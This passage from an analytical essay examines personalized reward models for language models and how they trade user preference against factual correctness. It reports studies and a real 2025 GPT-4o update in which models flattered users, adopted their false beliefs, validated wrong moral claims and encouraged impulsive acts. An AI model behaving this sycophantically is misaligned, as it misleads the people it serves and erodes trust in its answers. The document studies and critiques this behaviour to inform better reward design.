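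Preferences also change for reasons other than learning what happened. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution, but point out that people also adapt to addictive or oppressive surroundings, and their later preferences are then no better informed than their earlier ones. The participants in *PRISM-X* tended to rate more sycophantic responses higher. A user who has talked to a flattering chatbot for a year might rate it highly in hindsight, and it would be hard to say whether she had learned what she likes or just got used to it. Choosing between her earlier and later judgments would require a reason beyond the judgments themselves.

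### Testing against one person's standard

Developers can test an ordinary language model after RLHF on mathematics or general knowledge, where the answers don't depend on the user. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that personalized methods have lacked tests of this kind. Researchers usually check whether the reward model predicts a person's other choices, and assume that better predictions lead to better responses.

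Rezk and colleagues tested this assumption for reward-guided decoding, which steers a language model while it writes and so avoids training a separate model for each user. At each step, the method scores the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and adds the one with the highest total:

score of a token = log probability under the language model + λ × personal reward

Here λ sets how strongly the reward steers the text. They then measured "policy accuracy", which is how often this combined score ranks the response a person chose above the one they rejected. If better reward models gave better guidance, the methods should rank in much the same order by policy accuracy as by how well their reward models predict choices.

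The ranking of personalization methods by reward-model accuracy mostly didn't match their ranking by policy accuracy. On the Reddit summaries, with users who had simple opposed preferences about style, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. Without ties, this means the rankings agreed on the order of 54% to 66% of pairs of methods, compared with 50% by chance. On PRISM, τ was 0.17 to 0.29. Some personalization did work on the summaries, where LoRe's policy accuracy was about 81%, compared with 62% to 65% for the unguided language model. But on PRISM, no personalized method predicted new users' choices as well as a pooled reward model, which was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the best personalized method.

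Policy accuracy still measures how well a method ranks existing responses, not what it writes. So Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, a benchmark in which each "user" is a researcher. The preferred response to an abstract is the researcher's own title, and the rejected one is the title of a paper with a similar abstract. The rejected titles are also written by people, because a simple classifier could recognise ones written by a language model. After learning from some of a researcher's pairs, each method writes titles for other abstracts by the same person, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words these share with the real titles. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter language model.

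| Method | Choices predicted correctly | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternative training | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| No reward model | – | 45.5 |
| Similar past examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The pooled model and LoRe are almost 20 points apart in predicting choices, but the titles they produce match the real ones equally well. PReF predicts choices no better than a coin flip, and its titles match almost as well. The results for VPL and the alternative version of LoRe varied greatly between runs. The best method used no reward model and instead put the researcher's choices on similar abstracts into the prompt. This helped language models with at least 3 billion parameters but not the smallest one.

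Rezk and colleagues also show why earlier evaluations can look better than this. In some work on reward-guided decoding, the same reward model guides the writing and scores the result. In their test of this setup, the pooled reward model scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although guidance had raised ROUGE-1 by only half a point.

Most of the guided titles scored about the same as titles written without guidance, so much of the result may come from the decoding method. That method has to score unfinished text, and most reward models learn only from complete responses. But a method designed to score text token by token did no better, so Rezk and colleagues suspect a deeper problem with guiding models as they write. Full training might still reveal differences between reward models that don't show up in decoding. The finding shows that a reward model can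 predict a person's choices and still fail to guide a model to write what that person would write.

Pref-LaMP also offers a partial defense of the descriptive position, because it tests a model against a fact about one person without assuming that her title is best for everyone. But the pooled model's 85% shows that most of these choices can be predicted without knowing who the researcher is. A person's writing is also an imperfect record of her preferences. A researcher might prefer a clearer title to the one she wrote, but its ROUGE-1 score would be lower because it uses different words.

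## Where a correct answer binds everyone

Even when a question is checkable, much of a good response to it can depend on the person asking.

### What can follow the person

Suppose a nine-year-old, a journalist and a political scientist all ask who the president of South Africa is. All three need the name Cyril Ramaphosa. The child may also need a sentence about what a president does, the journalist may want only the name, and the political scientist may want to start with how parliament elects presidents. The answer's length, order, examples and difficulty can vary with the user's preferences, and a user-conditioned reward model is a reasonable way to learn those preferences.

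Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, similarly separate affective alignment, which concerns tone, empathy and rapport, from epistemic alignment, which concerns whether a model adopts the user's beliefs. They argue that personalization should ideally change how a model communicates without affecting its accuracy. This distinction is harder to maintain when the choice of what to include changes what the reader believes. For example, a short answer about a vaccine may mislead without stating anything false if it lists the side effects but omits how rare they are.

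Many questions are also only partly checkable. Someone who asks whether to take a painkiller with her blood-pressure tablets needs to know whether the two drugs interact, which is the same for everyone. She also needs advice that fits her age and kidney function, which don't depend on her preferences. Only how much risk she will accept for how much relief is up to her. Contested history is similar. We can check the date on which Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, but not how to divide the blame for the First World War. We can also check whether historians still disagree about the blame, so a response that calls the question settled is wrong for every reader.

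In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) classify users' claims as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religion or values, or unverifiable because they report a private experience. They count agreement as a failure only when the claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. This seems a better test than counting every agreement as sycophancy, since a chatbot should agree with a user who is right.

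### The personalization tax

Tuning a reward model to one person's tastes could make it worse at recognising correct answers, even if that person never asked for a wrong one. Dong and colleagues call such a loss of general abilities the personalization tax. They tuned a reward model that was already good at reasoning and safety on choices from their two synthetic datasets and from the Reddit summaries. They then tested it on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs. The model passes an item when it gives the higher score to the response that is better by the benchmark's standard.

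Dong and colleagues report losses of up to 20% on the synthetic datasets and almost none on the Reddit summaries. But further training on almost anything can make a network forget some of what it had learned. The paper's detailed results include a control for this, a model tuned on the same dataset with everyone's choices pooled. The table shows accuracy on three parts of RewardBench.

| Dataset used for tuning | Whose choices | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
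|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| P-SOUPS (synthetic) | Everyone's, pooled | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| P-SOUPS (synthetic) | One person's | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Personal-LLM (synthetic) | Everyone's, pooled | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| Personal-LLM (synthetic) | One person's | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| Reddit summaries | Everyone's, pooled | 87% | 83% | 95% |
| Reddit summaries | One person's | 93% | 84% | 97% |

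The pooled model lost more than the individual models on every dataset and every part of the test, so these results don't show that personalization causes the loss, and "tax" is a misleading name for it. The individual models' 20-point loss was in ordinary chat, while their worst losses were 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning.

The pooled model probably did so badly on P-SOUPS because its simulated users contradict each other on nearly every pair. A model trained on one user had consistent choices to learn from. After tuning, the pooled model predicted 49% of the users' choices, no better than chance, so the training had drawbacks without teaching it anything about the users. A model given each user's ID in the prompt did no better, predicting 50% of choices, and its accuracy on reasoning fell to 54%.

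A developer who tunes a reward model to individuals in this way would still make it worse at safety. None of the simulated users in P-SOUPS prefers faulty reasoning or dangerous advice, but they never have to choose against either, much as Li and colleagues' simulated readers never had to reject a blank summary. One remedy is to keep some of the original safety and reasoning pairs in the training data while tuning.

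### Telling a language model who is asking

Developers personalize many chatbots by putting a user profile or notes from earlier conversations into the prompt, without a user-conditioned reward model. Studies of this practice test the language model, not a reward model, so they provide only indirect evidence about user-conditioned scores. But they can show whether information about a person makes a model more likely to go along with that person's errors.

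Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 language models on 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented person. Some messages make factual claims, and others concern morals, the user's view of themselves, the user's own work, or the nature of AI. The researchers compared responses to the same message with and without added context. A language model graded whether each response agreed where it shouldn't, and its grades matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples.

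A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A long conversation about mathematics, science and coding, without a profile, lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so length alone did not explain the increase. When such a conversation came between the profile and the message, the total increase was only 2.42 points.

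Kelley and Riedl found no such effect on questions with correct answers. They gave nine language models 999 multiple-choice questions in philosophy and law from MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test. In one condition, the user expressed a strong belief in a randomly chosen wrong answer. In another, the prompt also began with an invented description of the user.

| Subject | Change in accuracy, wrong belief only | Change in accuracy, wrong belief and description |
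|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | −14 points | −15 points |
| Law | −15 points | −16 points |

The models adopted the wrong answer almost entirely because of the user's opinion. The description had no significant effect on how often most of them did so, and Mistral Small 3.2 adopted the wrong answer less often with the description (57.2%) than without it (67.8%).

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kelley and Riedl picked their descriptions at random, so the descriptions had no particular connection to the question, like the profiles of the wrong person that had little effect on the 14 models. A description of someone's age and personality gives a model no reason to think that person is right about a point of law. A profile that fits the message might give it one, for instance by showing that a false claim about nutrition comes from someone who has built her life around a diet. Kelley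 and Riedl also allowed only one-letter answers, so the models could not partly agree.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing errors that are tied to the user's profile. It has 1,700 questions built from the long conversations of 20 people, and it compares language models with and without systems that store and retrieve memories of the user. Memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%, but about three-quarters of the questions test for irrelevant or repetitive use of personal details. The 100 questions that bear on correctness each contain a factual error related to the user's profile, and a score of 100 means that the model always resisted the error. Depending on the memory system, GPT-4o-mini fell from 81 without memory to between 38 and 44, and the open model Qwen3-32B fell from 92 to between 52 and 60.

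That is a large effect on checkable claims, but it comes from a small set of questions that a language model wrote to invite agreement. Hu and colleagues attribute over-personalization partly to memory systems retrieving memories even when none is relevant. The language models then gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Filtering or compressing the memories helped somewhat, but often made legitimate personalization worse.

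The least artificial evidence comes from Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They recorded two weeks of chatbot use by 38 students, who averaged 90 queries each. They then asked five language models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

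| Model | Sycophantic responses without context | Estimated change with a profile of the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change |

Giving the first three models the student's actual conversations raised the rate by only 2 to 12 points. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may matter more than the information. The outcome also rests on a Reddit forum's verdict, which a reasonable adviser could reject, so it isn't a checkable answer.

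Personal information doesn't always make a model more compliant. When Kelley and Riedl asked for advice on everyday problems, responses that drew on a description of the user challenged the user's framing more often than generic ones did. In debates, the personalized responses were "more open" to the user's position 70% of the time, but the judge was told to treat hedging as openness, so a polite refusal to give way could count as openness. In debates of ten rounds, a description of the user didn't by itself significantly change how often the model reversed its position, though opponents who argued from invented personal experience got it to reverse more often.

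### Do annotators reward agreement?

A reward model can also learn to favour agreement from its training comparisons, whether or not it is conditioned on the person. To check how far training on three preference datasets would cause this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded responses in 41,783 examples where the user had made a claim, and compared how agreeable the chosen and rejected responses were.

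| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen response less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, paid workers chose the more helpful response. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreeable responses weak, though in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena it was often strong where the user's claim was valid. These findings weaken the common explanation that chatbots flatter people because annotators like flattery.

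The data could still do harm. Excluding ties, annotators chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. In the running example, a similar preference of 58% for the short vaccine explanation was enough for strong optimization to produce it 96% of the time. The comparison is rough, because agreeable responses may also be better in other ways, and a reward model that could detect those qualities would give agreement itself less credit. But a reward model that can't tell valid claims from invalid ones may learn from the valid ones that agreeing earns a higher score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention this risk, but they didn't train a reward model on these data.

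The datasets also differ on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreeing with the user does most harm. The more agreeable response had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. The annotators came from different places and worked under different instructions, so it is hard to say which figure describes people in general. Participants in *PRISM-X* gave higher ratings to more sycophantic responses, which is a reason not to rely on the lowest figure.

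Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a language model on another kind of reward, grades from a second language model that followed a written rubric. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. One rubric, for social harmony, rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, rubrics that emphasized these values led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of responses on average, compared with 36.9% for rubrics that emphasized their opposites. The effect is modest, and its direction varied for 20 values picked at random. Still, the result shows that a reward can penalize correction without anyone intending it.

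### Anchors, bonuses and gates

If people's choices don't reliably favour correct answers, a developer has to put correctness into the reward some other way. One method is to add anchors, which are pairs whose correct order has been verified, and train on them with the usual Bradley–Terry loss as if every person had picked the correct response.

Anchors serve the same purpose as the gold pairs in Crowd-BT. They also help determine how much of a score is shared and how much is personal, which choices alone don't fully determine.

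They have to compete with the person's own choices, however. The six annotators in the running example pick Zuma 90% of the time. If the developer adds w verified pairs for each of their choices, the reward model that fits the data best gives them a chance of picking Ramaphosa of

(0.1 + w)/(1 + w)

The chance that Ramaphosa is preferred passes 50% only when w, the number of verified pairs per annotator choice, is greater than 0.8. With one verified pair per choice, the chance is 55%, and the score favours Ramaphosa by 0.20. The score then no longer describes these annotators, who will still pick Zuma nine times out of ten. Nobody can verify every question in advance, so the developer has to hope that the model generalizes from the verified questions to the rest.

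A second method checks each response as the system produces it, and adds a bonus b to the personal score if the answer is correct:

total = r(x,y,u) + b × c(x,y), where c is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one

A gate instead uses the same check to remove incorrect responses, as a bound on personalization would. The personal score then ranks only the responses that remain.

Suppose a user likes short answers and believes Zuma is president. The table compares four responses with a bonus of 1 and with a gate.

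| Response | Personal score | With bonus of 1 | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, short | 2.0 | **2.0** | removed |
| Wrong, long | 1.0 | 1.0 | removed |
| Correct, short | 0.8 | 1.8 | **0.8** |
| Correct, long | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The sum picks the short response that names Zuma, while the gate picks the short response that names Ramaphosa, which gives the user the length she likes and the correct name.

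A bonus above 1.2 would also have worked here. But a user whose scores are twice as large, because she chooses more consistently, would need a bonus above 2.4, so a fixed bonus fails for the people who hold an error most firmly. Training also doesn't make the language model always give the highest-scoring answer. With τ = 0.1 and even odds at the start, the model names Zuma about 88% of the time when the bonus is 1. A bonus of 1.5 gives the correct short answer the highest score, but the model still names Zuma about 5% of the time.

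If the personal scores have a limited range, a correctness bonus larger than that range puts every correct response above every incorrect one. Poddar and colleagues scale each user's scores to between 0 and 1, so any bonus above 1 would be enough. A gate has the same effect, because no preference can outweigh it.

The main objection to gates is that they apply to every user even when the check is wrong. If the developer's list of presidents is a month out of date after an election, the gate rejects the right name for everyone, including users who know the result. If the reward instead adds correctness and preference scores, the preferences of well-informed users could outweigh the bad label. A gate therefore suits questions where the check is more reliable than the user, such as arithmetic or whether a program runs.

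A gate also requires a yes-or-no verdict, and many responses can't be judged simply right or wrong. A long explanation of vaccines might make 20 claims and get one minor detail wrong. Rejecting it in favour of a vague response with no errors would be a mistake. For the patient with blood-pressure tablets, a gate could check the statement about how the drugs interact, and her own preferences could determine how to weigh risk against relief. On the causes of the First World War, it could check dates and quotations but little else.

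Even a perfect check for false statements can miss a misleading omission. Suppose the same user asks what President Zuma's main policies are. A response that describes his policies in office without mentioning that he has left may contain no false statement. It would then pass the gate, and her personal score would favour it over a response that corrects her. A developer would also need to check for such cases, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader does with its separate categories for omission and implicit validation. Otherwise, training on the personal score will push the model towards whatever errors the gate doesn't detect.

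Another practical problem is that a gate relies on the personal score to rank correct responses, but someone who usually chose wrong ones has given the reward model little evidence about which correct ones she prefers. In the table, her taste for short answers shows up whether the answer is right or wrong, but if her tastes depended more on content, the score might be a poor guide to her preferences among the correct responses.

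Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a gate could also go at the input, where a system would withhold or shorten the user's profile when a question calls for factual correction and use it otherwise. Nobody would then have to verify the answer, but the system would have to recognise the kind of question before the model responds, and the painkiller question calls for both factual correction and use of the profile.

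### A weighted sum for agents

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, built a system that measures general quality and personal preference separately and then adds the two. They train agents, language models that plan and use tools over several steps. In their example, an agent is asked to plan a day in Tokyo, and one user wants museums while another wants sights connected with anime. They point out that reinforcement learning for agents has relied mostly on tasks with one verifiable answer, whereas this request has many answers.

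Their training method, PARPO, gives each attempt at a task two rewards. One covers general quality, such as completing the task and following a coherent procedure. The other estimates how well the attempt suits the user. PARPO puts both on comparable scales before combining them. For general quality, it subtracts the average for a group of attempts at the same prompt and divides by their standard deviation. For preference, it divides by a running standard deviation of that user's own rewards, after subtracting the larger of two baselines:

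- the group's average personal reward
- the user's running average minus a margin.

The results are called advantages, and the final one is a weighted sum:

total advantage = w_base × quality advantage + w_pers × personal advantage

Training makes attempts with a positive total more likely and those with a negative total less likely.

Zhang and colleagues' "anchor" is the running average of the scores of a user's attempts so far, and it does not use verified labels. It adjusts for differences in how widely users' scores are spread, a problem that also affects bonuses, and it would do so equally well if all the attempts were wrong.

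The four responses above show what PARPO's sum can and can't do. Suppose the quality reward is 1 for the correct responses and 0 for the others, both parts of the sum have equal weight, and this user's past rewards have the same average and spread as their rewards for these four responses.

| Response | Quality advantage | Personal advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, short | −1 | +1.47 | +0.47 |
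| Wrong, long | −1 | +0.07 | −0.93 |
| Correct, short | +1 | −0.21 | +0.79 |
| Correct, long | +1 | −1.33 | −0.33 |

The correct short response now ranks first, because rescaling gives correctness more weight than the bonus of 1 did. But the wrong short response also has a positive total, so this training step would make it more likely too, while making the correct long one less likely. If the personal weight is more than about 1.2 times the quality weight, the wrong short response ranks first again.

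Zhang and colleagues prove that when users prefer different things, optimizing for each user is never worse than optimizing for everyone together, if success is measured by the reward that each user's preferences assign. This measure is mostly reasonable for a Tokyo itinerary, although both tourists need the museum or the shop to be open when they arrive. For the South African question, giving the six Zuma's name as the answer would count as an improvement.

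Personalization reportedly improved, with factual and logical quality maintained, in experiments on two versions of a benchmark for personalized agents and on an agent for a large Chinese shopping platform. This suggests that adding preference and quality together can work when they seldom conflict. It is weak evidence about users who want something false, since the users in these experiments differ mostly in which plan or product suits them.

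The reward model behind PARPO's personal score gives more weight to less popular items when it learns a user's interests, to separate real interests from a habit of following the crowd. This is sensible for shopping, where buying a best-seller is weak evidence of any one buyer's tastes. But on a checkable question, the popular answer is often popular because it is correct, and the same rule could treat knowing it as conformity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that separating interests from conformity in the network's structure doesn't guarantee that the model has found real preferences.

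### A deployed sum that tipped towards approval

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 is an example of what can happen when a developer adds a signal of user approval to a combined reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

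The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that this signal is often useful, but that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". In a weighted sum, this can happen even if the primary signal's weight stays the same. If the primary signal favours one response by 1 and a new term favours the other by 1.2, their order reverses.

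OpenAI did not condition this reward on the user. It pooled ratings from many people to train one model for all of them, and the problem still occurred. Conditioning might have made it worse for some users, since the model could have learned which of them gave higher ratings when it encouraged their anger. It might also have spared people who dislike flattery.

The usual checks didn't stop the release either. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article on the episode, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but attributes the decision to launch to positive results from user tests. Those tests measured approval, as the new reward did, so they could hardly show that approval was the problem.

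In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is closer to the hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues tested, and to offer more personalization features so that users could control how ChatGPT behaves. A gate on factual correctness would have caught little of the update's sycophancy, because a response can encourage someone to act on their anger without saying anything false.
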